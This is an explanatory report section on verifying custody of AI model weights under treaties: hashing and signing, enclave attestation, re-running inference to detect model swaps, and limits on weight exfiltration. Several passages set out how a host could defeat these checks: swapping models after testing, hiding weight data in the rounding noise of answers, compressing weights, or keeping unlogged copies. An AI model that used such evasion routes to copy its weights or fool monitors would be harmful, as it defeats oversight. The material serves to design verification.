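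## Following model weights, which can be copied

If a host diverts a warhead, a count can reveal that it is missing. Model weights, the numbers an AI model learned in training, are stored as a file that can be copied without changing the original. A data centre could therefore pass every check of its chips and seals while a second copy of the model ran in another country.

Custody of weights therefore involves three claims that must be proved separately: that a file is unchanged, that it is the one now running, and that no other copy exists.

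### Is the file unchanged?

A hash shows whether model weights have changed, as it does for a document. At a gigabyte a second, hashing a one-terabyte file takes about 17 minutes, and inspectors can repeat the check as often as they like without learning the weights. Unlike a second measurement of a warhead, a matching hash confirms that the whole file is unchanged. The weak point, as with a seal reader, is the computer that does the checking, since a dishonest host could program it to display the expected result.

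Developers already have tools for signing models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced free software that works with models of any format and size. Nvidia signs each model version in its catalogue, together with a list of the hashes of all that version's files.

Often, though, people run a different file from the one the developer signed. Someone may quantize a model, storing each weight with fewer bits, to make it cheaper to run, and the smaller file has a different hash. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most downloaded collections of quantized files in one common format on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Of the 198 that had a weight file, none came with enough information for an outsider to recreate the quantized file from the original and compare hashes.

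The problem was mostly poor record-keeping. For four of the collections, Liu and Tsai supplied the settings that the publishers had left out, then recreated seven of eight files bit for bit on one type of processor and five of eight on another. One of those settings affects how the computer rounds numbers. A treaty could require the host to record these settings.

### Is this the file that is running?

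A host could give inspectors a harmless model to test and then serve a different one to users. Hashing the file on disk will not reveal the swap, because a computer can store one model and run another. To detect it, inspectors can either get evidence from the hardware that runs the model or rerun some of the model's computations themselves.

The hardware method uses an enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory the machine's other software cannot read or change. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a procedure that works roughly like this:

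1. The enclave starts from published software and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a statement containing the software's hash and the key.
2. The developer and the auditor check the statement. The developer then sends in the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test.
3. The enclave hashes the weights, runs the test and publishes a signed statement that links the hash to the result.
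4. When the developer later loads a model for users, the enclave hashes that one too. If the hash differs from that of the tested model, the enclave stops.
5. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the tested model.

Step 4 detects the swap between test and use. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes adding a new random number to each statement, which stops the host from reusing an old statement, as with an electronic seal.

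The prototype ran a small quantized (compressed) Llama model on ordinary processors. It produced 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, compared with 202 for a less compressed version on a graphics chip, and each token cost about 48 times as much. Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics chips with enclaves could reduce the overhead to about five times.

Trust is a bigger obstacle than cost, because everyone has to rely on the company that made the chip, and in a treaty between two rival countries that company may be based in one of them. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state.

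Repeating the work avoids relying on the host's chips. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, take advantage of the way language models choose words. A model calculates how likely each possible next token is, and a random number then decides among them. If inspectors know the seed that generated the random numbers, they can work out what the model should have written:

1. The host logs each prompt and answer, along with the model version and the seed.
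2. Once the log is fixed, inspectors pick a random sample from it.
3. On a computer they trust, they run each prompt and answer through the declared model in a single pass, which is faster than writing the answer again.
4. At each position, they compare the host's token with the one that the model and seed should have produced.

If the host tested one model and served another, too many tokens will differ. An honest host won't match perfectly, because rounding varies with the type of chip and how busy it is, but more than 98% of tokens matched in the tests. The method almost perfectly distinguished a model quantized to four bits from the original within 300 tokens, while a subtler change typically took 1,000 to 5,000. With one of the three models, the standard score missed the smallest changes when the two sides used different chips, so inspectors would do better to use the same type of chip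 as the host.

A host might use a different model for only a few answers, so inspectors need a large sample, as they do when only a few seals in a batch are bad. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that 3,200 checks would give a 96% chance of catching a host that misreports one record in 1,000. This assumes that every check recognises a false record, but a 20-token answer may be too short to reveal one.

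Inspectors also need the weights to repeat the work, but a host will not hand over a secret model. The two sides would have to build a computing facility that both trust not to leak, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

Customers of commercial AI services don't have the seed and often don't have the weights, so they can test only the text they receive. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with the published weights. Quantization might explain some of the mismatches, so they don't prove fraud. A newer test, *API-TAIL* (2026), is designed to detect services that use a cheaper model for some requests. When the substitute produced 10% of the answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and it wrongly flagged honest services up to 6.9% of the time.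 With those error rates, it could help inspectors decide where to look but could not support an accusation. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) evaluated several earlier tests of this kind and suggested using enclaves to get firmer proof.

All these methods check only the answers that inspectors or customers see. If the host runs a second model on the same chips and keeps its answers out of the log, the sample will still pass the checks.

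### Does another copy exist?

A seal on the file cannot show whether the weights have been copied, because copying does not alter the file. Inspectors can only guard the machines that hold the weights and every route out of them. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep a model's weights inside one data centre and then monitoring that data centre closely.

A slow network link is one such safeguard. The time needed to send a file of $S$ bytes over a link that carries $R$ bits a second is

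$$t=\frac{8S}{R}$$

For one terabyte, or $10^{12}$ bytes, this gives

$$\frac{8\times10^{12}}{10^{9}}=8{,}000\ \text{s}\approx2.2\ \text{hours}\qquad\text{at 1 gigabit per second}$$

$$\frac{8\times10^{12}}{10^{6}}=8{,}000{,}000\ \text{s}\approx93\ \text{days}\qquad\text{at 1 megabit per second}$$

With the slower link, inspectors might have three months to notice the transfer. But the calculation leaves out several ways to shorten it or avoid the link altogether:

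- **Compression.** Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, made a small test model 16 times smaller with little loss of performance, and the transfer time would shrink in proportion.
- **Derived models.** Someone might train a smaller model on the original's answers and recreate much of what it can do, a risk that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses. The original weights would never cross the link.
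- **Removable media.** A one-terabyte memory card is the size of a fingernail. No portal monitor would detect its radiation, because it emits none, so inspectors would have to control every drive and port and search the staff.
- **Earlier copies.** If someone copied the weights before monitoring began, nothing the inspectors do at the site will reveal it. Monitoring from the start of training would close this gap for new models, but not for existing ones.

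For a model that anyone can download, the third claim is false from the start.

One megabit a second is also far too slow for a data centre that serves customers. Cankaya and colleagues consider a site with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second. At four bytes a token, the text alone would need about 13 gigabits a second, enough to carry one terabyte in just over ten minutes. Inspectors there would have to limit only the data that the host can't explain.

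Rechecking the answers can help with this too. A host could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary answers by changing some of the words, but a comparison with the seed would reveal most of the changes. The host could then hide data only in the small differences that rounding produces even when the host is honest. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues estimated in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) that, for one model, these differences left less than 0.5% of the original capacity for hidden data. If a service sends out a terabyte a day, secretly copying a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

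That protection weakens as the site grows. Cankaya and colleagues applied the same estimate to their 200,000 chips and found that the host could still hide about 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a terabyte in under three days. This is a worst case, in which every chip is fully busy and the host controls all the answers. The remedy is to make the calculations exactly repeatable, so that an honest host's answers have no rounding differences. Cankaya and colleagues report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has published software for this, supposedly with little loss of speed.

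They also designed a gateway for every data cable into and out of the site. It hashes all traffic, so inspectors can later ask the host to produce what it sent. It overwrites technical fields that could carry hidden data, using random numbers that both sides help generate. It also releases data on a fixed schedule so that timing can't carry a message. Splitters in the optical fibres let each side watch what the other's equipment sends, so neither has to trust the other's processors.

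The gateway was still a design in June 2026, although its designers thought a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. It would be useless if the host could send data out another way, such as by hidden radio or over the power lines. Inspectors would have to search the building for these channels, much as they search a disassembly cell for a second exit.

### Keeping a record of versions

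Developers often change their models. They may train a model further on new data (fine-tuning), store its weights at lower precision (quantization), or correct a fault. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so an inspector with only the original hash could not tell a routine update from a swap for a different model.

A signed record of versions might solve this, much as the proposed Warhead Passport would record a warhead's moves and repairs. Each entry would contain the hashes of the old and new weights and a description of the change. Liu and Tsai propose that whoever makes a quantized file sign a list of everything that went into it, so that others could repeat the conversion. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) proposes a more general system that keeps a signed record of every change to a model. Outsiders can then check that the right organisations carried out the expected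 steps in the expected order. The team tried it on the fine-tuning of two small language models.

The host has to keep such a record from the beginning. Training rarely gives exactly the same result twice, so nobody can reconstruct a missing history by retraining the model, as *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out.

However, inspectors can check parts of a recorded history. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts from the published hash of a base model and divides its fine-tuning into blocks, each covering a few layers and a few training steps. The company doing the training saves the state of the model at the edges of each block and gives the customer the hashes of these states. The customer later chooses some blocks, and an enclave recalculates them without revealing the weights. Only one block has to fit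 in the enclave, so the method can work for models that are too large to train inside one.

With two language models, this added between 11% and 36% to the training time, depending mainly on block size, and required 131 to 304 gigabytes of storage for every 2,048 training examples. Checking ten of 1,000 blocks at random would have about a 65% chance of revealing tampering if the company had altered 100 of them, but only a 1% chance if it had altered one. Jin and colleagues reply that most attacks have to affect particular blocks, such as those where the training data enter, and that the customer can concentrate on those.

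A verified history shows where a model came from, but not how it behaves. A little fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour a lot, so an agreement would have to specify which changes require a new safety test. The record also can't include a version that someone made from a secret copy. If inspectors found such a copy, a watermark hidden in the weights might show where it came from. Brown and colleagues found that this method needs few resources and is reasonably robust.

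### Hopes and doubts

In 2023 Baker thought that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying AI treaties in general could become about as manageable as those of nuclear arms control. The preparations would include secure ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and a limited early system that governments could expand later. Scher and Thiergart also think verification is feasible if governments want it badly enough, but they say most of the methods need years of research.

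In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expect states to be able to get around monitoring built into or attached to chips until research makes substantial progress. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposal under which several parties would have to approve a training run cryptographically before it could start. This might help prevent undeclared versions, but nobody has built a prototype.

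Cankaya and colleagues think that trying to stop every bit from leaking out of a data centre is probably futile. Small leaks may not matter much for weights, because a few stray bits are not a usable model. A single undetected copy of the weights is a greater problem, because its owner can duplicate it as often as they like.

For this reason, people may be a better source of evidence about hidden copies than any device. Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence alongside the technical methods. They are unsure how well these would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. One person with a memory card can copy a model, but running a large one for many users takes many chips and staff. Inspectors who track the chips may be able to limit what a hidden copy can do, even if they never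 find it.
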